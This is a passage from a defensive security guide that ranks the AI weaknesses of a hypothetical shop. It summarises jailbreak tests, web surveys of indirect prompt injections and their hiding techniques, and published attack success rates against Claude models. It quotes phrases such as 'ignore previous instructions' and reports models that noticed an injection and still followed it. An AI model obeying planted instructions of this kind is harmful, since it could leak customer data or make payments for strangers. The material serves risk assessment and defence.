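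In a separate test in the system card, attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, so the test measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds without assuming that attempts are independent. The test leaves out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products, so customers should find it harder to jailbreak Astra than the attackers in the test did.

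Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests. Resistance to persuasion differed a lot between Fable 5 and 5.1, so these figures are at best a rough guide to the newer models.

### Accounts, limits and bans

With a limit of 20 messages a day per account, making 1,000 attempts in a day would take 50 accounts, costing $13. A search of 36 messages would take only two accounts, costing 52 cents. Message limits therefore hinder people who repeat copied prompts much more than people who use an adaptive tool. The limit would barely affect the first round of Franco's search, which used at most 12 messages and produced about half of the successes.

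Bans can be more effective because failed attempts trigger them, and an attacker fails many times. Suppose a filter detects every failed jailbreak and the shop bans an account after the third. Each account then gives the attacker three attempts, so 1,000 attempts take about 333 accounts and cost $87. If the filter detects only half of the failures, each account lasts for about twice as many attempts and the cost falls by half.

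A stricter rule would also ban more innocent customers. Suppose the shop's 8,000 customers each send ten messages a month and the filter wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000. Banning customers at the first flag would remove about 80 a month. Waiting for a third flag within the month would, in theory, remove about one every 90 years.

That second figure assumes the filter's mistakes are independent, which they aren't. A crude filter will find a swear word in "Scunthorpe", an English town, so a customer who lives there could be banned for giving their address three times. A person should review bans, at least for accounts with a history of real orders.

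OpenAI can restrict accounts it considers risky without banning them. The model then refuses a wider range of requests, and OpenAI's monitoring systems look at more context. An innocent user restricted by mistake loses some help but keeps the account. An attacker may also take longer to notice the restriction than a ban, and waste more attempts.

Monitoring across conversations helps against people who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, as Trajectory Labs did. It works less well if they spread the pieces across several accounts, and hardly at all if they use models from different companies, because each company sees only its own part.

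The shop also has reason to control its visitors because the model's provider may cut off the shop if any of them send abusive requests. The provider receives all the visitors' messages through the shop's key and may be unable to tell them apart.

### Identity-checked access

Some requests are dangerous or useful depending on who makes them. A thief and a security tester hired by a bank may ask for the same program, so no classifier can tell them apart from the request alone. The developer can refuse both or find out who is asking.

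Anthropic now offers two versions of the same model on this basis (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. OpenAI similarly restricted Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers before expanding access for defenders.

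This arrangement lets a developer make the public version stricter, because blocking a borderline request does less damage if professionals can get what they need elsewhere. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests to Fable 5 so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this a "safety margin". This hurts people with legitimate work who haven't gained approval, perhaps because they work alone or have never heard of the programme.

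Letting approved accounts use the model for tasks it otherwise refuses also gives criminals a reason to steal those accounts. Someone who controls one doesn't need a jailbreak for those tasks, so testers should treat a weak login on such an account as a way round the model's safeguards. The developer can at least monitor a few known organisations much more closely than it can monitor the public.

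The shop can't reasonably check customers' identities before answering questions about its products, but it can apply the same principle by keeping sensitive abilities out of the public assistant. The assistant currently reads only product pages, so a successful jailbreak produces nothing worse than text. If the assistant could issue refunds, the same jailbreaks could cost the shop money.

### Can the shop ignore jailbreaks that do little harm?

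Most successful jailbreaks probably do little damage. A rude verse is only annoying, and an explanation the model is supposed to refuse may be available in any library. On this view, the shop should ignore common jailbreaks and work on weaknesses that expose customers' data.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks supports part of this argument. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. A jailbreak that adds nothing to those tools rates zero, however impressive its output looks. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. This would have been serious before anybody knew about the flaw, but it now rates zero because every scanner detects it.

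Measuring what an attacker gains from a jailbreak is better than counting forbidden sentences, but someone other than the developer should be able to check the result, because developers have an interest in how the test is applied. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak soon after Fable 5's launch and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real one.

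A rare jailbreak can become common overnight, which weakens the argument for ignoring common ones. The scale allows for this by also rating how many tasks a technique works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily attackers can obtain it. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero for availability, but the same technique gets the maximum if someone posts it on a forum. Like CVSS, the scale mixes severity with likelihood, so testers who multiply its rating by their own estimate of likelihood would count publicity twice.

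The risk that someone publishes a jailbreak can add more expected harm than ordinary attempts do, even when each success does little harm. Suppose every rude verse costs the shop £10 in complaints and staff time. If 0.1% of 3,000 monthly attempts succeed, the shop gets an average of three verses a month, which cost £30. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each month that a skilled visitor finds a reliable prompt and posts it, and that 500 people use it successfully before the shop reacts. That adds an average of five verses, or £50, a month. If the shop could block the prompt after 50 uses, the average added cost would fall to £5 a month.

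This matters more if a skilled attacker's discovery also works for other people. The techniques Trajectory Labs found were specific to each task and took a lot of manual work, so publishing them would have helped few beginners. A single persuasive message is much easier to copy, and Franco found that such messages worked almost as often on Fable 5.1 as a full adaptive search. The shop's assistant is more exposed to these messages because a visitor can paste one in.

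The shop can practise its response. A tester could pretend that a working prompt has appeared on a forum on a Friday evening, then time how long the shop takes to notice it and either block it or switch the assistant off.

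## Prompt injections planted in web pages and messages

A visitor who wants to jailbreak the shop's public assistant has to type every attempt into the chat window, where the shop can limit messages and ban people who keep failing. Neither measure works against someone who plants an indirect prompt injection in a web page or an email, because that person needs no account and never talks to the assistant. They write the text once and wait for an AI system to read it.

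Planted text can stay in place for a long time. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took pages that contained injections in October 2025 and looked for archived copies from a year earlier. About 66% of the copies they found already contained an injection. Planting text also takes little skill, because people can reuse wording that others have written. The researchers sorted 15,387 injections into 363 templates, and 54 of the templates covered 95% of the injections.

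Like someone who emails the shop, the author gets little feedback. They usually don't learn which systems read the text, let alone whether any followed its instructions.

### The conditions for harm

An injection does harm only if the system reads it, the model follows it, the model can access data or tools worth misusing, and nothing stops the resulting action.

Whether the text reaches the model depends on the software that fetches it. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The program that extracted the page's text dropped two, which were in a code comment and an image description. It kept the other four, including white text on a white background and text one pixel in size, because it ignored the styling that hid them. One of these four told the model to tell Saxton that the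 bin service was free, although the visible text gave the cost as £52.

Whether the model follows planted instructions depends partly on how much authority its user gives them. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, tested three Claude models on instructions in HTTP headers, the technical notes that a server sends with each page but browsers don't display. By default, the models detected the instructions but did not follow them. When the user had asked them to do as the site said, they complied seven times out of nine. An employee who tells the shop's email assistant (W3) to do whatever the customer asks would give strangers similar authority.

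A planted instruction to delete a database does nothing if the assistant can only write summaries. Attackers rarely know what the assistant reading their text can do, so most planted instructions are guesses. Even if the guess is right, a payment limit or an employee who has to approve the action may prevent the harm.

The shop can multiply these chances together. Suppose 90% of the injections that people email to the shop reach the email assistant, and the model obeys 1% of those. The assistant can search customer files and send replies, so it has the access an attacker needs. If it sends replies on its own, each injection has a 0.9% chance of doing harm. If an employee reads every reply first and catches four out of five bad ones, the chance falls to 0.18%. A model that obeyed a fifth as often would reduce the risk by the same amount, but the shop can't retrain the model, and it can add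 the approval step tomorrow. However, employees who approve hundreds of replies a week will probably stop reading them closely.

### What people plant on the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI", but most matches came from articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used a language model to judge whether each suspicious text belonged on its page, and people checked the results.

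Most of the remaining injections were pranks, requests for accurate summaries, attempts to get AI tools to recommend a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were malicious. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes some designed to make AI systems collect login credentials and email them to the attacker. Others were meant to delete every file on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

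Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the totals, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

Khodayari and colleagues do give totals. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages, for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by hand, often in groups. They found injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. They then added more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They had searched these only for pages containing the phrases, so the additions show what kinds of injection exist but not how common they are. The combined collection has these aims, with some injections counted under more than one:

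| Aim | Injections | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or page | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

There were fewer authors than hosts. One template, which tells models to repeat a fixed text forever, appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts, and one operator or one piece of software probably put it on most of them.

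Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 on injections it had found in live web pages through its own monitoring. It identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording them, such as splitting a command across several parts of a page or replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. A scam advertisement for "military glasses" contained 24 injections intended to get an AI ad checker to approve it. Injections on other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, output the word "cabbage" five million times, or send $5,000 through PayPal.

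Social engineering, such as claiming to be an administrator, made up 85.2% of the methods Unit 42 saw for getting round a model's safeguards, so the existence of 22 techniques doesn't mean the attacks are sophisticated.

Unit 42 classed 14.2% of its cases as attempts to destroy data. The nearest category in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, instructions to run harmful commands, makes up only 1%. The most likely reason is that a security firm's monitoring encounters more malicious pages than a general archive does. Unit 42 published no totals, so the shop can't use its percentages to estimate how often an agent will meet such a page.

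### What the surveys could not see

The surveys are a poor guide to how often customers will plant text in the shop's product reviews. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse automated visitors, so it has little social media. Only 1.8% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were in comments and other text from users, while site operators had put 80.6% on their own pages. None of the three studies covered private email, which is how an outsider would reach the shop's email assistant.

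Searching for known phrases also finds mainly the injections that contain them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tell the model to drop its current task, but many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions". A skilled attacker could write a request that looks like part of an ordinary invoice, and both their search and Google's would probably miss it.

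A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send everyone else a normal page. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, so the detection this requires is already in use. An attacker targeting one company can send the injection only to that company.

The surveys also recorded what people planted, not what happened afterwards. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an injection getting past an ad checker in real use. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an operator whose checker approved a scam might mistake the approval for an ordinary error.

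### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the planted text works by taking 100 of the injections and asking 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer and counted an injection as successful when the model followed it instead of its task.

| Format of the page | Models obeyed | Models failed to give a usable answer |
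|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's full response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed injected instructions in plain text 8% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for larger and commercial models. The researchers think this happens because plain text removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

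Many of the failures on HTML happened because the page was too long for the model, which crashed and so could not follow any instructions. Excluding those trials raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, so most of the difference from plain text remains.

The 3.9% may still understate how often models obey the injections they receive. Converting a page to plain text usually removes comments and headers, as it removed two of Saxton's six instructions, so some of the 100 injections probably never reached the models in that format. But obeying was sometimes harmless, as when models switched to German. The models were also only given pages to summarise, so the trials don't show whether an agent with tools would send an email or make a payment.

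The model's warnings were not a reliable sign of safety either. In six trials, it pointed out the injection but still followed it, so testers need to read whole answers here too.

### Authors who are not criminals

In December 2026, a developer in China reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had started returning errors that contained instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the instructions were to provide information that the developer's requests didn't require: the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

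Alibaba Cloud said that the text was a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that the company would have used the answers only for security. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts. The explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the text in reply to a single request. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and another user could not reproduce the behaviour.

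The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own address. An agent that trusted everything from a verified supplier would have trusted these instructions too. The shop's list of everyone who can supply text to its assistants should therefore include the companies whose software its agents use, since that text includes the software's error messages.

Many other injections are defensive. People who wrote those in the "protecting" and "exposing" rows of the table of aims mostly want automated programs to leave their content alone or reveal themselves. Even Unit 42's article begins with a note telling AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes. These writers increase the number of injections an agent encounters, but few of them would exploit a success. An assistant that obeys them may refuse to summarise a page, but it doesn't leak customer data.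 The Alibaba text was different because an agent that obeyed it would have leaked the same details whatever the company intended.

### Tests by skilled attackers

AI companies test their models against much better injections. Anthropic has used an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. In its 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protective measures and 11.2% with them, according to Andrews.

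Later results depend heavily on the task and the number of attempts. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 and 4.8 results mostly from VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 results from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI models.

| Claude model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
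|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Coding, against an adaptive attacker | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | Not given |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Gray Swan's general test | Not given | 5.5% after 15 |
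| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general test | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |

Attacks on Opus 4.8 also succeeded about 31% of the time in a browser before safeguards were added. Two months later, every attack on Opus 5 failed in 129 browser scenarios. That is a big improvement, but attacks could work in 2% of such scenarios and still fail in all 129 by chance. The result applies to Anthropic's own software, and the shop's email assistant may lack some of its protections. Only the two rows for Gray Swan's general test are directly comparable, because the other tests used different tasks or attackers.

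The repeated attempts matter more for email than for a single text planted on a web page, because an attacker can send the shop 15 different messages for almost nothing. However, the attackers in these tests could generally see how the model reacted and improve their next attempt, while an attacker who emails the shop may get no reply.

### Why skilled attacks are rare on the web

Khodayari and colleagues found that planted text succeeded against commercial models 0.6% of the time, averaged over all four formats. This is compatible with the success rates of 7% and 17.8% in company tests, because a company's testers know what the model can do, choose a goal it can carry out and design the text for that model. Most web authors write one fixed sentence for any machine that happens to read it.

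In 2025, researchers published working injection prompts for stealing data, but Google found no significant use of them on the web. Jailbreaks spread much faster, perhaps because anyone who copies one sees within seconds whether it works. Someone who copies an injection may never find out whether it worked, and so has little to report on a forum.

Google explains the gap by noting that injections used to be difficult to write and that even a successful one gained little, because AI systems often failed to carry out the harmful action. The gain depends strongly on what agents can do, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 10,000 agents read a page, 1% of them can make payments, and each successful injection brings in £50. An attacker who copies an instruction that works on 0.6% of those 100 agents can expect £30. A skilled attacker whose text works on 5% can expect £250, which wouldn't pay for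 many hours of work. If 30% of the agents could make payments, the skilled attacker could expect £7,500.

Low benefits are a more convincing part of this explanation than high costs. Copying a published prompt takes almost no money or effort, so high costs can't explain why attackers ignored the prompts from 2025. Low benefits could, especially when criminals had easier ways to make money. Buying one victim's saved passwords for $10 gives much more predictable results than hiding a sentence on a web page. Costs and benefits also explain little about the behavior of pranksters, who don't need to earn anything.

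Skilled attacks may also be more common than they seem. Google's search would have missed private email and pages that show their injections only to AI agents. Google acknowledges that limited sophistication may be only part of what is happening. Its explanation for the shortage of skilled attacks is reasonable, but nobody has properly measured that shortage.

### Google's forecast and later evidence

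Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication "in the near future", because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to carry out attacks. It gives no date or amount, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. If malicious cases kept rising by 32% every three months, they would triple in a year.

There are signs that criminals are taking prompt injection more seriously. In the same week as Google's report, the security firm Forcepoint described ten live injections, including attempts to commit fraud and steal API keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* adds that one contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions. Forcepoint also found the same templates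 on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools, which may be right, although pranksters share templates too.

In July, the security firm Zscaler documented two campaigns in which attackers worked to get AI agents to read their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers first pushed the pages up the search results and then hid instructions in them. One page posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

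Andrews's survey, published in October, is weak evidence against Google's forecast. Among 217 million page responses from September, only 30 sites sent injection attempts in their headers, and 22 of those were pranks. But many programs discard headers before the model sees the page, so a thief would be unlikely to put an injection there. None of these later reports repeats Google's search, so they don't show whether the 32% rise continued.

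Successful attacks can increase much more slowly than attempts if models become more resistant. If attempts tripled while the success rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, as it did between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, successes would rise by only 9%. A company that runs a small, cheap model on plain text would get little of that added resistance.

The shop can get better evidence about its own risk by searching old emails for hidden text and common injection phrases. If it searched all 12,000 emails it received last year and found no injections, it could be fairly confident of receiving no more than about three a year at the same rate. That estimate would cover only injections the search can recognise, and it could fail once someone started targeting the shop. To see what would happen then, a tester can email the assistant a harmless hidden instruction, such as a request to include a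 particular word in its reply, and check whether the text reached the model and whether the reply contained the word.

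## Ranking the weaknesses

To choose what to test first, the shop has to combine the harm each weakness could cause with who can reach it, how much skill an attack takes, and roughly how often people try and succeed. Security organisations have published several methods for doing this. Some add or multiply scores and others use fixed rules, and they produce quite different rankings of the shop's five weaknesses.

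### Scoring attackers and their access

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has one of the best-known methods. A tester picks the most worrying group of attackers, rates eight factors from 0 to 9 and takes the average as the likelihood. An average below 3 is low, 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The last two columns give the shop's ratings for abusive text from the public assistant (W1) and for an administrator who changes the order agent's instructions (W5).

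| Factor | OWASP's scale | W1 | W5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' skill | 1 for none, 9 for experience of breaking into systems | 1 | 6 |
| Motive | 1 for little or no reward, 9 for a high reward | 1 | 4 |
| Opportunity | 0 if attackers need full access, 9 if they need none | 9 | 0 |
| Size of the group | 2 for administrators, 6 for logged-in users, 9 for anonymous internet users | 9 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 for practically impossible, 9 if automated tools exist | 7 | 7 |
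| Ease of exploitation | 1 for theoretical, 9 if automated tools exist | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness of the weakness | 1 for unknown, 9 for public knowledge | 9 | 6 |
| Detection | 1 if the application detects attacks, 9 if it logs nothing | 3 | 8 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 4.75 |

Both weaknesses are rated medium, even though somebody is almost certain to jailbreak the public assistant this month and the shop may never have an administrator who sabotages it. The averages are close because a high rating on one factor offsets a low rating on another. OWASP counts access twice, since opportunity and size both measure it, but even that has little effect. Although going from anonymous visitors to administrators cuts the number of possible attackers from billions to a handful, it lowers the two ratings by 16 points in total, which reduces the average of the eight factors by only two points.

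The skill factor has caused the most argument. OWASP rates skilled attackers higher because they are more likely to succeed. But a weakness that beginners can exploit has more potential attackers, so some people think the scale should be reversed. OWASP's *Talk:How to value the real risk* records editors undoing each other's changes over this in 2018. One of them argued that the skill an attack requires is a property of the weakness, and that people were confusing it with ease of exploitation. That seems right, but the direction of the scale affects the result. If the shop reversed it and rated W1's unskilled visitors 9, W1's average would rise to 6.5, which is high. OWASP now refuses edits on this and points readers to more established methods.

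To get an overall rating, the tester combines likelihood with impact, preferably the impact on the business. In OWASP's example, a flaw with medium likelihood would be a high risk based on its serious technical damage, but the final rating is low because it would hardly hurt the business. Similarly, W1 is a low risk because a rude verse has little impact, while the loss of the customer records makes W5 a high risk.

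*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts this kind of scoring to AI systems by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5. An attack gets a likelihood of 1 if it takes significant resources and has no public tools. It gets a 5 if automated tools let almost anyone carry it out, as with direct prompt injection. An impact of 5 covers leaks of personal data and a complete bypass of the model's safeguards. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and below 6 is low.

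This likelihood scale suits low-skill attackers, but it leaves out access. An administrator needs no tools and hardly any skill to edit the order agent's instructions, so W5 gets a likelihood of 5 and the maximum score of 25, even though very few people have the access to do it.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried their method on a test chatbot that read customers' emails, as the shop's email assistant (W3) does. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time, and they scored the risk at 4 × 5 = 20. After they stripped formatting code from the emails and marked where each email began and ended, attacks succeeded 15% of the time and the score fell to 2 × 5 = 10, or medium.

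These results come from one small model in a sandbox, and some of the published rates must be rounded, because 75% of 30 attempts is not a whole number. The new score also understates the risk from repeated attempts. The fix made each attempt much less likely to succeed, but if outsiders send the chatbot 20 malicious emails in a month and each has an independent 15% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 96%.

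OWASP is also developing AIVSS, a scoring system specifically for AI agents, and announced the latest draft, v0.8, in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

### Fixed rules

Microsoft (2023) added a severity table for AI flaws to its ratings for ordinary software. In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's rights, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops one step to "important".

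"Without the victim doing anything" can include attacks that require the victim to use the assistant normally. EchoLeak's discoverers called it a "zero-click" flaw, although it worked only if the employee later asked Copilot a question. On that reading, W3 is critical if the assistant sends replies by itself and important if an employee has to approve them. The lower rating is justified only if employees keep reading the replies closely.

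The order agent (W4) also counts as critical, because its leak requires no action from the customer whose order is exposed. Microsoft's table has no row for how many people could attack or whether they need a login, though the company says it also considers ease of exploitation. Microsoft can reasonably leave out the number of potential attackers because its products have so many users that almost any flaw will attract one, but a small shop can't assume the same about its own flaws.

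Microsoft gives W1 no severity. For offensive language and other problems with content, it decides only whether to investigate, based partly on how detailed the model's answer is and whether people could find the information elsewhere. It also doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, so a tester who spent two days getting the shop's assistant to reveal its standing instructions would have found nothing Microsoft would fix.

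In Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set each flaw's repair deadline using four facts: whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken in.

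| Exposure and automation | Not on the list, partial control | Not on the list, total control | On the list, partial control | On the list, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Exposed, not automatable | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
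| Exposed, automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and check |

Known exploitation affects the deadline most. If two flaws differ only in whether they are on the list of known exploited flaws, the listed one has an earlier deadline in seven of eight cases. Exposure and automation each bring the deadline forward in six of eight cases.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that, at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Agencies had 180 days to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for the US government, gave its providers until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules.

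The shop can find three of the four answers for a catalogued flaw in public databases, although CISA's database covers fewer than half of all flaws (Verma and Hindman, 2026, *SSVC Just Got Teeth*). The fourth answer is whether the shop's own machine is exposed, and the shop needs its access list for that because no database records it. CERT/CC counts a machine as exposed if "unauthenticated or untrusted entities" can reach it over a public network. A machine behind a login therefore still counts as exposed if any stranger can register, as on W4.

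W3 is harder to classify because only staff can open the email assistant, but strangers can get text into it by email. Exposed is the better classification, because strangers can attack the assistant without an account. If an attacker could automate the emails and get the assistant to disclose everything it can read, CERT/CC would count that as total control. The deadline would then be three days if the shop treated the assistant as exposed, and 60 days if it treated it as unexposed.

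Inside Privacy explains that the directive applies to flaws with an entry in the public catalogue, so it doesn't strictly cover any of this. The shop can still use its questions, but the one about known exploitation will rarely help with prompt injections. Even for ordinary software, a flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence that nobody exploits it. According to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, 94% of the flaws with evidence of exploitation are missing from the list.

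Different methods can also rate the same catalogued AI flaw differently. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let an outsider obtain information from Microsoft's assistant. It had a critical CVSS score of 9.3. CISA's analysts rated its technical impact as total, but they recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not automate it. Under CISA's table, an agency with a flaw like this on its own machine would have 14 days to fix it if the machine was exposed, and could otherwise wait for the next upgrade.

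### Attacks that need a person

Tenable, which sells software for ranking flaws, warns against relying too heavily on whether attackers can automate an attack. It analysed more than 154,000 flaws that CISA had assessed and found that attackers cannot automate 61% of those they actively exploit. The finding may be correct, but Tenable makes this point on a page promoting its software as a way to comply with the directive, and it benefits if customers think CISA's four questions are not enough.

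The objection works against a cruder rule than the one CISA issued. Under the directive, every flaw on CISA's list has a deadline of 14 days or less, or three days if it also gives total control of an exposed machine. These deadlines apply whether or not attackers can automate the flaw. Tenable applauds the directive in *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

Like the shares of exploited flaws that need no login, the 61% needs a base rate. Tenable doesn't give one directly, but we can make a rough estimate from its calculation that taking machines off the public internet would let agencies defer 76.7% of flaws to the next upgrade. CISA's table lets agencies defer a flaw only if it is not on the list and attackers cannot automate the attack. If the 76.7% refers to all the flaws Tenable analysed, attackers can automate at most about 23% of them, compared with 39% of the exploited ones. The odds ratio is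 (0.39 ÷ 0.61) ÷ (0.23 ÷ 0.77), or about 2.1. Attackers are therefore roughly twice as likely to exploit a flaw if they can automate the attack, which supports CISA's decision to ask about automation.

Tenable's conclusion that most real attacks are targeted doesn't follow, because CISA's analysts answer "yes" only if attackers could reliably automate all four stages of an attack: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. An attacker who has to do one stage by hand can still attack hundreds of companies. CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* adds that "no" means only that the analyst couldn't sketch a plausible way to automate every stage, and recommends assuming "yes" if nothing is known. Some existing answers may also be out of date, since the Cairn agents that broke into a university server did most of these stages themselves, including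 finding the flaw.

### The shop's expected losses

The shop rates all five weaknesses by each method:

| Weakness | OWASP | STRIDE-AI | Microsoft's AI table | CISA's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1: abusive text from the public chat | Low | 10 (medium) | No severity | 14 days |
| W2: agent-building server without a login | Critical | 25 (critical) | Not covered | 3 days |
| W3: staff email assistant | High | 20 (critical) | Critical, or important with approval | 3 days |
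| W4: another customer's order | Medium | 25 (critical) | Critical | 14 days |
| W5: changed instructions | High | 25 (critical) | Not covered | Next upgrade |

Some of these ratings are debatable. W1 scores 10 on STRIDE-AI if the tester gives a rude verse an impact of 2, but 25 if the tester counts any jailbreak as a complete bypass of the safeguards. W2 is at or near the top under every method that covers it. Ratings vary most for W5, which is critical under one method but can wait for the next upgrade under another. After examining measures including CVSS, EPSS and CISA's list, Beardsley argues that no single one is enough to rank flaws.

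The shop could instead estimate how much money it expects to lose through each weakness in a month. To do this, it has to state how many people will try, how often they will succeed and how much each success costs, so anyone who disagrees can see which number to change. The shop also no longer needs a separate scale for skill, because the more skill a weakness takes to exploit, the fewer people will try.

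The shop has grown since it made its access list and now has 200,000 visitors a month, 50,000 registered customers and six administrators. It has moved the public assistant to a cheaper model, which visitors can jailbreak in 2% of attempts. It has also told the order agent to refuse questions about other people's orders, and the agent now reveals such an order in 1% of attempts, down from 50%.

For W1 and W4, the expected loss is the average number of successes multiplied by the damage from each, because every abusive reply or leaked order does separate harm. For the others, it is the chance of at least one success multiplied by the damage from that success, because once one intruder has, for example, copied the keys on the trial server, a second adds much less damage.

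| Weakness | Attempts in a month | Result | Cost | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 | 300 scans, 1% succeed | 95% chance of a break-in | $500,000 | About $475,000 |
| W3 | 20 planted emails, 1% succeed | 18% chance of a leak | $300,000 | About $55,000 |
| W4 | 0.02% of 50,000 customers make 5 attempts each, 1% succeed | 0.5 leaks on average | $20,000 each | $10,000 |
| W1 | 0.5% of 200,000 visitors make 4 attempts each, 2% succeed | 80 abusive replies on average | $50 each | $4,000 |
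| W5 | Each of 6 administrators has a 0.1% chance of trying, 90% succeed | 0.54% chance of a leak | $300,000 | About $1,600 |

W1, the weakness in the public assistant, draws the most attacks but ranks fourth. Visitors make 4,000 attempts on it and succeed 80 times, more than all the other attackers combined, but each success costs the shop very little. A tester who ranked weaknesses by number of alerts would start with W1 and could spend weeks on a problem that costs less than a hundredth as much as W2.

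The email assistant comes second even though only staff can log in to it. A leak through W3 costs the same $300,000 as one through W5, but W3's expected loss is over 30 times higher because strangers can attack it by email.

Access still explains much of the ranking. The two most expensive weaknesses can be exploited without an account, and only administrators can exploit the least expensive one. But W1 needs no account either, and it is less expensive than those two. Access mainly affects how many people try to exploit a weakness, and differences in cost per incident can easily outweigh that. A break-in through W2, for example, costs 10,000 times as much as an abusive reply.

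### How easily the order changes

All of these figures are estimates, so the shop should find out which ones would change the order if they were wrong.

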